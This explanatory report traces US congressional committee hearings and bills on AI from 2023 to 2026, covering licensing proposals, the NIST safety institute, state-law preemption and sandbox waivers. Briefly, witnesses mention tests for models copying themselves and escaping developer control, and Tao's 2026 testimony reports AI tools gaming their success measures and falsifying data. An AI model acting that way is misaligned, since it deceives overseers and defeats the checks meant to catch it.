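# Congressional committee leaders and their AI hearings, 2023–2026

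## Committee powers and the Senate Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024

The US Congress questions companies and experts mainly through its committees, and since May 2023 a small group of committee leaders has done much of the questioning about artificial intelligence. A chair from the majority party leads each committee or subcommittee and decides what hearings it holds. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party.

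Most witnesses come because the committee invites them. A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House chairs can do this alone, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. The chairs of Senate Judiciary and Senate Commerce generally need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. Hearings don't change the law by themselves. To advance a bill, a committee usually holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill dies if Congress hasn't enacted it by the end of that Congress's two-year term. The 118th Congress, where this report begins, ran from January 2023 to January 2025.

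Four committees matter most here. Senate Judiciary oversees the courts and the Justice Department, so it considers who can sue an AI company and for what. Senate Commerce handles consumer protection, communications and technical standards. House Science covers federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. The House select committee on China investigates chip exports and Chinese AI companies and can make recommendations, but it cannot mark up bills.

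### May 16, 2023: a licence for powerful models

In the 118th Congress, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two began a series of hearings called "Oversight of A.I." The official transcript of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), opens with a recording of what sounded like Blumenthal warning about disinformation and biased algorithms. ChatGPT had written the script, and voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio. Blumenthal then asked the room to imagine the same voice endorsing a Ukrainian surrender. He said Congress had missed its chance with social media and now had the same choice again.

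Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for specific rules in plain English, Altman proposed three: an agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by outside experts. One of the tests would check whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control.

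Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman where the threshold for requiring a licence should fall. Altman answered that the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as changing what a person believes or does, or helping to create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he had in mind future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The licence he proposed would therefore not have covered the products OpenAI was then selling, for which the company relied on its own procedures. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), describes more than six months of testing and adjustment before the release of GPT-4,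 with outside specialists trying to provoke harmful answers.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant until a commission licenses it, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes. Graham then asked whether there should be an agency, more nimble than Congress, that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Altman again said yes, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, also supported the agency.

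Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Under her proposal, companies would tell people when they were dealing with a machine and would assess high-risk systems for bias and other harms. Existing regulators could enforce much of this in their own fields. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she answered "I don't think so", though she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

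Two Democrats found weak points in IBM's position. Chris Coons of Delaware said the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono raised a more basic problem. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule that sorts systems by use is hard to apply to it. Late in the hearing, Montgomery conceded to Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. The remaining disagreement was mostly about timing, as she did not want action on present harms to wait while Congress built a new body.

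Marcus was less willing than Altman to rely on the companies' good intentions. He wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and a monitoring agency that could recall products afterwards. He argued that outsiders who don't know what data a model has learned from cannot tell whether it is solving a new problem or repeating an answer it has already seen, so they cannot judge how accurate it will be on anything new. Blumenthal, a former federal prosecutor and state attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked scientific expertise.

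### Section 230 and the right to sue

Hawley distrusted the agency idea for another reason. He thought the industries that agencies regulate usually end up controlling them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a federal right of action, which would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue. Altman thought people could sue already. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit takes effect sooner than the lawsuit itself.

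Graham asked Altman whether OpenAI claimed protection under Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Altman said it did not, and that Section 230 was not "even the right framework." Marcus distinguished between reproducing someone else's content and generating new content, and the legal question depends on that distinction. A chatbot's answer is hard to describe as another person's post. But Marcus also said that nobody yet knew for certain whether the law applied, and that question was for the courts to settle.

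In June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity from civil claims and criminal charges where the conduct at issue involved a company's use or provision of generative AI. The bill would have taken away a defence without creating a new ground for suing, so a plaintiff would still have needed to show that the company had broken an existing law. This made it narrower than Hawley's proposal in May, and narrower than his description of it at the next hearing as guaranteeing every American's right to go to court. It was broad in another respect, because the word "involves" could have allowed claims against a platform that added an AI feature to a post even if a user had written the harmful part.

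The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over Section 230, rather than to Judiciary, where its two sponsors had held their hearings. Commerce never marked it up. On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure without a recorded vote that any senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ranking member of Commerce, objected. The bill died when the 118th Congress ended.

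### July 25, 2023: three warnings from researchers

By the second hearing, Blumenthal had decided that a regulator was necessary and that it should also fund research into countermeasures. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which he welcomed but called unspecific and unenforceable. In the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), all three witnesses considered the danger serious but disagreed about the remedy.

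Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, focused on biological weapons. Some steps in making them require specialised knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which helps keep the public safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply this knowledge, and found that models at the time filled in some steps, "incompletely and unreliably." Extending the trend from this one study, Amodei projected a substantial risk that models would fill in all the steps within two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for chips and models, require new models to pass safety tests before public release, and fund research on the tests, since nobody yet knew how to detect everything a model could do. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran the tests, provided it happened quickly.

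Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the founders of modern machine learning, said that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now believed it might arrive within years or decades. He wanted to license the people and organisations working on powerful systems. He thought that some would ignore any rule, so he also proposed a group of secure laboratories to work on defences against AI that had escaped control. He wanted the laboratories spread across several allied countries in case one of the governments stopped being democratic.

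Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put more emphasis on recalls. He said that if a system broke into other computers or helped a terrorist build a weapon, the government should take it off the market until the developer could show that it would not do so again. Russell estimated that AGI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times what the National Science Foundation spends on all its sciences. No public agency could match that sum, but he argued that a credible threat of recall would push the companies to spend their own money on understanding their systems.

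Hawley spent much of his time on who owned the technology. Amodei confirmed that press reports of Google investing $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent were broadly correct. Hawley doubted that an ethical company would keep control of its technology once a much larger company had funded it. Blumenthal asked about a duty to report serious failures, like the one in aviation, and all three witnesses supported it.

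### September 2023: the Bipartisan Framework

On September 8, 2023, the two senators announced a framework for a US AI law, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office is a few hundred words long and has five parts. The first is a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The second is legal accountability. The oversight body and private citizens could sue companies, and Section 230 would not protect AI. The third part would have Congress use export controls (federal limits on selling listed goods abroad) and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The fourth covers transparency, including watermarks or other technical labels on deepfakes, a public database of models and incidents, and data access for independent researchers. The last covers consumers and children. People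 would learn when a company was using AI to make an important decision about them and could request a human review, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

Licensing would apply to developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. They would register with the oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and share enforcement with state attorneys general, an office both senators had held. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which partly addressed Hawley's worry about agencies.

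The senators did not say how sophisticated a model had to be to need a licence, whether a developer needed the licence before training or only before release, or what would happen to a developer who went ahead without one. The answers would have determined how much the law mattered to a company planning a new model.

The subcommittee took up the framework at its third hearing on September 12, the same afternoon that a Senate Commerce subcommittee held its own AI hearing. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed the framework, calling it "a strong and positive step" in written testimony quoted in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). He supported licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, an independent agency, and "safety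 brakes" for AI that controls infrastructure such as the electricity grid, comparable to the circuit breaker in a house.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, accepted stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, many of which already had regulators. But he called AGI that escapes human control "science fiction, not reality", arguing that people will always decide how much power to give a model. That claim contradicted what Bengio and Russell had told the same senators seven weeks earlier. It also assumes that people will remain able to take the power back, which Russell doubted. Dally added that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, so rules would fail without international cooperation. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in that argument, since it sold the chips that export controls would restrict.

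Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought Congress risked doing too little. He called transparency rules, bias reduction and ethical principles half measures on their own. A company can disclose what a harmful system does and keep using it, and an accurate facial recognition system may be more dangerous to the people it tracks than a faulty one. He asked Congress to ban some uses of AI and to impose legal duties of loyalty that would bar companies from using AI against the interests of the people who rely on them.

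### Who gains from a licence

Marcus, who supported licensing, raised the main objection to it at the first hearing. He warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules become so burdensome that only the biggest companies can meet them. Altman agreed and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, leaving room for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. It is easy to be suspicious of this position, because a company that already has lawyers, testers and a finished model loses little from a licence and may gain protection from competitors that have none of these.

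The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, replied more fully in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It wanted the law to set thresholds so that only the most advanced systems needed a full licence, and it wanted the oversight body to revise those thresholds as training methods improved. Models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for detecting fraud or forecasting demand, would get approval through a fast-track form.

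This deals reasonably well with small developers but does much less for open models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that offers a model only through its own service can change it or switch it off after an accident. Developers cannot recall copies of a model they have published, so a regulator would have to be satisfied in advance about everything that strangers might do with it. The centre also favoured joint and several liability, under which a victim could recover damages from the original developer when the person who misused the model could not pay. That might be enough to deter developers from publishing models they would otherwise give away.

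Bengio, a lifelong advocate of open source, accepted restrictions on the open release of the largest models. In July he had told the subcommittee that governments should stop further releases of them, because a bad actor can cheaply adapt a published model to a harmful purpose. Amodei thought the open models released so far carried limited risk but worried about future ones. Dally wanted AI tools "widely available to everyone, not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms." A threshold narrows this dispute but doesn't end it, because licensing would probably still restrict the open release of models above the threshold. Whether that is a flaw or the goal depends on how dangerous one expects those models to be.

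In 2023, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports that expected a bill based on the framework. The senators did not introduce the whole framework as a bill in the 118th Congress, so Congress never had to decide on it in full. From 2025, the senators took up parts of it in separate bills.

### September 17, 2024: the insiders

The series continued in 2024 with hearings on journalism in January and election deepfakes in April. On September 17, Blumenthal and Hawley called four witnesses who had worked at AI companies or helped govern them.

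Helen Toner had left OpenAI's board in November 2023, after it dismissed Altman and he returned within days. She told the senators that outsiders tended to dismiss talk of AGI as marketing, but the leading companies were treating it as a serious goal. She said many people at those companies thought they might reach it in ten or twenty years, and some thought they might in one to three. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI's technical staff in 2024, thought it could take as little as three years. Even the longer estimates were uncomfortable for Congress, which had spent sixteen months on the subject without passing a licensing rule.

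Saunders also testified that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. His testimony bore on the framework's third part, because export controls on chips do little good if someone can steal the finished model.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, said that companies reward people for launching products, and that careful study of the training data or of who might be harmed slows a launch down. She wanted developers to analyse and document their systems routinely. She also described how isolated an employee is when deciding whether to report a problem, often without knowing which disclosures the law protects.

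The witnesses came closest to a common request on whistleblower protection. Existing protections mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the witnesses was legal. An engineer who thought a model unsafe to release might have no violation to report. Saunders asked for a safe way to take such concerns to the government and for independent testing before and after release. Toner asked for disclosure requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more public research on measuring what AI can do, more technical staff in government, and clearer liability for harm.

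David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, called voluntary self-regulation by the companies a myth. He thought Congress already had the ideas it needed, and asked the senators to pass the framework they had published a year earlier, which included licensing and liability.

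## AI standards and research at Senate Commerce, 2023–2024, and House Science, 2023–2026

Senate Commerce and House Science both oversee NIST, and many of their AI bills gave the agency new work. The committees focused on funding tests that would show whether a model was dangerous. This was a more modest aim than that of the Judiciary senators, who during the same years wanted a body that could refuse permission for dangerous models.

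### What NIST and its AI institute do

NIST develops ways to measure things such as the strength of materials and the security of encryption, and publishes standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. It cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after the president signed an executive order on AI. The institute's staff write guidelines and test advanced models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and shifted its focus to national security and foreign competition. That September, CAISI published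 an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than the American models it tested.

Congress had not passed a law creating the institute, so a president could close it or change its purpose. Both committees tried to make it more secure by authorising it, which means establishing it in law. An authorisation usually also sets how much Congress may spend on a body, but separate appropriations bills provide the money.

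Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired House Science in the 118th Congress, explained his preference for this approach in October 2023. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2023), he warned that rushing to regulate AI could harm innovation and American leadership, and asked for "a measured approach". His committee's jurisdiction was another reason for the preference, since funding and standards were the tools it had.

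Standards and licences can work together. A licensing body would have needed reliable tests before it could refuse anyone a licence, and Amodei had told the Judiciary subcommittee that nobody yet knew how to detect everything a model could do. But if a test is voluntary, a company can decline to take it, or do badly and release the model anyway.

### Cantwell's hearings on transparency and privacy

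Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired Senate Commerce in the 118th Congress. John Hickenlooper of Colorado chaired its consumer protection subcommittee, which held the committee's first hearing on AI transparency on September 12, 2023. Victoria Espinel, who led the software trade group BSA, wanted companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems before using them. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group WITNESS, supported labels that show how a video or image was made, but did not want them to expose who made it, because a journalist or activist in a dangerous country might need anonymity.

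The full committee held a hearing on privacy on July 11, 2024. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that AI can infer sensitive facts about people from ordinary data, which weakens any privacy law that protects only a fixed list of sensitive data. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued for limits on how much data companies may collect. Morgan Reed, who represented app developers, wanted a single national privacy law to replace differing state laws.

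Cantwell had her own proposals on both subjects. She drafted the American Privacy Rights Act with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of House Energy and Commerce. It would have limited companies' use of personal data and let people sue, but it stalled after the House committee cancelled a markup in June 2024. Her COPIED Act would have directed NIST to develop standards for labelling AI-generated content and barred people from removing the labels. It died without a committee vote.

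### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Cantwell's bill on the AI Safety Institute, the Future of AI Innovation Act, got further. She introduced it on April 18, 2024, with Hickenlooper and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. According to the committee's summary, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reproduced, the institute would have worked with companies and federal agencies on voluntary standards and developed performance benchmarks, evaluations and standards for documenting AI systems. The bill would also have set up testbeds with the national laboratories for researchers to evaluate models.

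None of this would have required a developer to submit a model. In practice, the bill would have secured the existence of the institute, whose funding was already a concern. In January 2024, Cantwell, Young and two other senators had asked appropriators for $10 million to set up the institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Six House members made the same request in February.

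The bill went to markup on July 31, 2024. By then it had seven sponsors, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it that week, as the AI policy publication Transformer reported. The companies had reason to support it, since it offered them common tests and a government partner without imposing a duty. Still, companies that took part would have given outside experts a better view of their models, which several Judiciary witnesses had also wanted.

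Ted Cruz, the committee's ranking member, tried to remove the provision establishing the institute. He also said he expected Donald Trump, if re-elected, to rescind Biden's executive order, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. If Congress had put the institute into law, a new president could have withdrawn the order without abolishing the institute.

Cruz lost on the institute but won several other amendments. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described one that would have required the White House science office to tell agencies to keep their AI policies free of the ideas that any race or sex is naturally better than others and that racism or sexism is fundamental to the country. Transformer quoted broader language that would have barred agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". NIST's framework treats managing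 harmful bias as part of making AI trustworthy, so the broader language could have restricted the new institute's recommendations.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). The committee approved another research measure, the CREATE AI Act, by 19–7. That bill would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics and students computing power and data they could not otherwise afford.

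All of these bills had little time left to pass. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a law firm's summary, noted that the committee had acted just before the August recess in an election year. Mintz thought passage unlikely and suggested that Senate leaders might attach AI provisions to legislation that Congress had to pass by December. They did not do this for the Future of AI Innovation Act, which never reached a vote of the full Senate and died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Another bill from the same markup, Cruz's Take It Down Act, became law in the next Congress, in May 2025. It covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

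Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Cruz had expected. The institute continued under its new name, but without the legal protection that Cantwell's bill would have given it.

### House Science under Lucas

Lucas's ranking member was Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and the two cooperated more closely than Cantwell and Cruz did. They held a full committee hearing on June 22, 2023, five weeks after Altman testified before the Judiciary subcommittee. According to the House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2023), its purpose was to discuss how the government could advance AI "in a trustworthy and beneficial manner". Lofgren said she was excited about the technology and listed misinformation, discrimination and threats to cybersecurity among its risks.

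Dewey Murdick, who directed CSET, the Georgetown technology policy centre, gave the committee three aims to balance. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), he said Congress should support innovation ("run faster"), limit misuse of the technology by authoritarian governments ("tech protect"), and make AI safer for the people who use it ("consumer safety"). These aims can conflict. For instance, publishing a model may help American researchers work faster, but it also makes the model available to authoritarian governments.

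Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, defended open science and open source. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher at Harvard, wanted independent researchers to have access to models and legal protection when testing them for faults. Her request suited a research committee because outside testing does not need a licensing agency, though companies must give testers access. The other panelists were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist.

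Six months later, on December 14, 2023, Lucas, Lofgren and the leaders of two subcommittees wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They asked how the new AI Safety Institute would fund outside research and who would oversee it, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported. They also doubted the quality of AI safety research. According to *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, from COSSA, an association of social science organisations, they complained of findings that mostly cited one another, too little rigorous criticism, and no agreement on the field's scope or basic definitions.

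This was a reasonable worry about a young field. If NIST's reputation rests on careful measurement, a poor grant could damage it, and companies have little reason to follow voluntary standards they don't respect. Three of the letter's six signers, Lofgren, Haley Stevens of Michigan and Jay Obernolte of California, also joined the February 2024 request for an extra $10 million, so the letter was not an attempt to undermine the institute. Lucas did not sign the request, which Stevens's office announced in *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

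On September 11, 2024, Lucas's committee marked up a group of AI bills. Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have given NIST's institute a legal basis under another name, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The committee also approved the House version of the CREATE AI Act, along with bills on AI education and training people to evaluate AI systems. The House and Senate committees had now each approved a bill to authorise the institute, but the two chambers never agreed on one. The House bills also expired in January 2025, and members reintroduced several in the next Congress.

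### Babin, DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, succeeded Lucas as chair in January 2025, and Lofgren remained ranking member. That month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones on several tests at a much lower reported cost. On April 8, 2025, the Research and Technology Subcommittee, which Obernolte now chaired, held a hearing on the model.

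Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defended export controls on chips. DeepSeek had obtained many of its chips before the US tightened the rules, so its success was weak evidence that the rules could not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, was more worried about domestic regulation and warned that many differing state laws would slow American developers. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University also testified. The House China committee published its own report on DeepSeek the same month.

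On January 14, 2026, the subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2026) linked the hearing to a planned renewal of the National AI Initiative Act, which has organised federal AI research since 2021. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*, Babin described Chinese AI as a source of research espionage and cyberattacks, and praised the Action Plan for using CAISI to help protect critical infrastructure. Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

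Lofgren generally supported the plan but thought it did too little about the risks. In her opening statement, she cited a case from earlier that month in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced thousands of nonconsensual sexual images, some of them of children (Lofgren, 2026). Other Democrats attacked the administration's campaign against state AI laws, according to Lima-Strong (2026) in *Transcript*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that Obernolte viewed that campaign more favorably.

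Babin's own position on state laws is less clear. In May 2025 he voted for the House budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the bill was so large that his vote is weak evidence of his view on that provision. In a February 2026 op-ed in *The Washington Times*, he called on Congress to "remove unnecessary barriers", which could refer to state laws or to other things (Babin, 2026). Obernolte has been much more specific. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override many state AI laws for three years, add safety provisions for the most advanced models, and put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

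### The June 2026 markup

On June 25, 2026, Babin's committee approved ten AI bills, eight of them unanimously. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte introduced with Babin and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, passed 29–0. It would put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), Lofgren called the bill critical and said the center's job was to measure the risks of advanced AI, share information and support research.

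The members disagreed more about the centre's budget than about the centre itself. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be higher than what the amendments proposed. He also said American AI companies had attracted about $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, roughly ten thousand times what the bill would authorise in a year.

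Obernolte nevertheless withdrew the amendment, along with another that would have lifted a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much money the centre needed. Babin did not want a fight over money to endanger the bill, and promised to settle the figure later. The bill they sent to the House therefore provided for a much smaller centre than both men had argued for.

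Two Democratic amendments gave the centre harder technical work. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. George Whitesides of California had the centre assess trends in autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop AI. The House Science Committee recorded both amendments as passing by voice vote. Autonomous AI research could make the centre's existing tests out of date, which makes the cap on experts look more serious.

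The other bills included voluntary measures. One would have NIST set up a programme and national database for reporting and tracking flaws in AI systems. Companies would not have to report flaws, although in 2023 Bengio, Russell and Amodei had all supported a duty to report serious failures. Another bill would produce optional templates for developers to document their models. The CREATE AI Act also came up again and passed 29–0.

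Lofgren welcomed all ten bills but complained about how the committee had handled them. She said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) that Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities and kept others from being considered. The committee rejected an amendment for AI centres at community colleges, and Foushee withdrew one that would have added child safety assessments to CAISI's work. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use if she offered an amendment about nearby communities. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.

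Babin put more weight on rivalry with China than Lucas had, and was more willing to fund the federal institute. CAISI's new emphasis on cybersecurity and foreign models probably made that funding easier for a Republican chair to support. On legislation, both preferred voluntary standards, research funding and training to new duties for developers, and Lucas cosponsored Lofgren's bill on the AI workforce in 2026.

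Lofgren hoped the House would take up the ten bills before the Congress ended. In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By early December there was still no sign of a House vote on the CAISI bill, and the term was due to end on January 3, 2027.

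### December 1, 2026: a mathematician asks for regulation

Obernolte's subcommittee held another AI hearing on December 1, 2026, about AI's benefits for Americans and scientific discovery. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and witnesses from a drug design company, a veterans' accessibility group and a space biotechnology company.

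In *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (2026), Tao described a new industrial revolution in mathematics. He said AI agents had solved many long-standing problems, often with little expertise from the people running them, and work that once took weeks or months now took hours. But he also called his field a "cautionary tale". He said mathematicians were now getting answers before anyone understood them, and students who handed their assignments to AI were not developing their own intuition.

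Tao was more worried about work that is harder to check than a proof. AI tools had gamed the measures of their own success and even falsified data to reach a goal, and safeguards designed to catch human fraud might not catch a highly capable model. He therefore asked for "strenuous testing and regulation of new models and capabilities", with help from the federal science laboratories. He also wanted far more people trained to audit and control AI, and suggested that Congress bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, its own scientific advisory agency, which it stopped funding in 1995.

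## State-law preemption and company liability in the Senate, 2025–2026

In January 2025, after Republicans won the Senate, Ted Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee and Maria Cantwell its ranking member. Josh Hawley took over the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Cruz wanted to protect AI companies from rules he thought would slow them down, above all state laws, while Hawley wanted to make it easier to sue and prosecute the companies.

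Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt narrowly, overriding only state rules that conflict with a federal one, or broadly, barring states from regulating the subject at all. It mattered for AI because the states had moved faster than Congress. In 2025 state legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A company that sells the same model everywhere has an obvious reason to prefer one national rule, but Congress had none to replace the state laws.

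### Altman's second Senate hearing

On May 8, 2025, Cruz held a hearing on how the US could stay ahead of China in AI. He praised the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s and warned against copying Europe. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He now said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for the American lead. He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. He thought NIST standards might help but did not think the industry needed them.

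The licence Altman proposed in 2023 was meant only for future, more capable systems. Such systems were closer by 2025, so the case for a licence does not seem to have weakened. But the political situation had changed, since the new chair and the new president both opposed that kind of rule.

The other witnesses spoke mostly about what companies needed to build and sell more. Su and Smith wanted other countries to adopt American technology, and Su warned that overly strict export controls could push customers towards other suppliers. Intrator asked for more energy and faster permits for data centres.

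### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Cruz took charge of the provision in the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but requires every provision to mainly concern federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test.

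Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The fund was part of a $42 billion broadband expansion programme, and Cantwell argued that the wording also put the states' existing broadband grants at risk. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new money.

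Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a particular reason to object because her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that would spare some state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on July 1, 2025. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

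The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. After Blackburn left the deal, the provision was going to lose, and its supporters had little to gain by voting for it on the record. The vote is therefore weak evidence that 99 senators opposed preemption in general, though it is good evidence that senators would not accept this moratorium.

President Trump took up the same idea in an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some leftover broadband money from states whose AI laws the department considered too burdensome. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, so Cruz still needed Congress to pass a bill.

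### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Cruz had also promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could try out AI products under relaxed rules. He introduced the bill, the SANDBOX Act, on September 10, 2025.

A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, naming the federal rule it wanted waived. It would have to explain why its product's benefits outweighed the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it planned to limit those risks. The office would send the application to the agency that enforces the rule, which would have 90 days to decide, with a possible extension. The office could treat silence as consent. If the application failed, the company could appeal to the office, which could overrule the agency. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for ten years in all.

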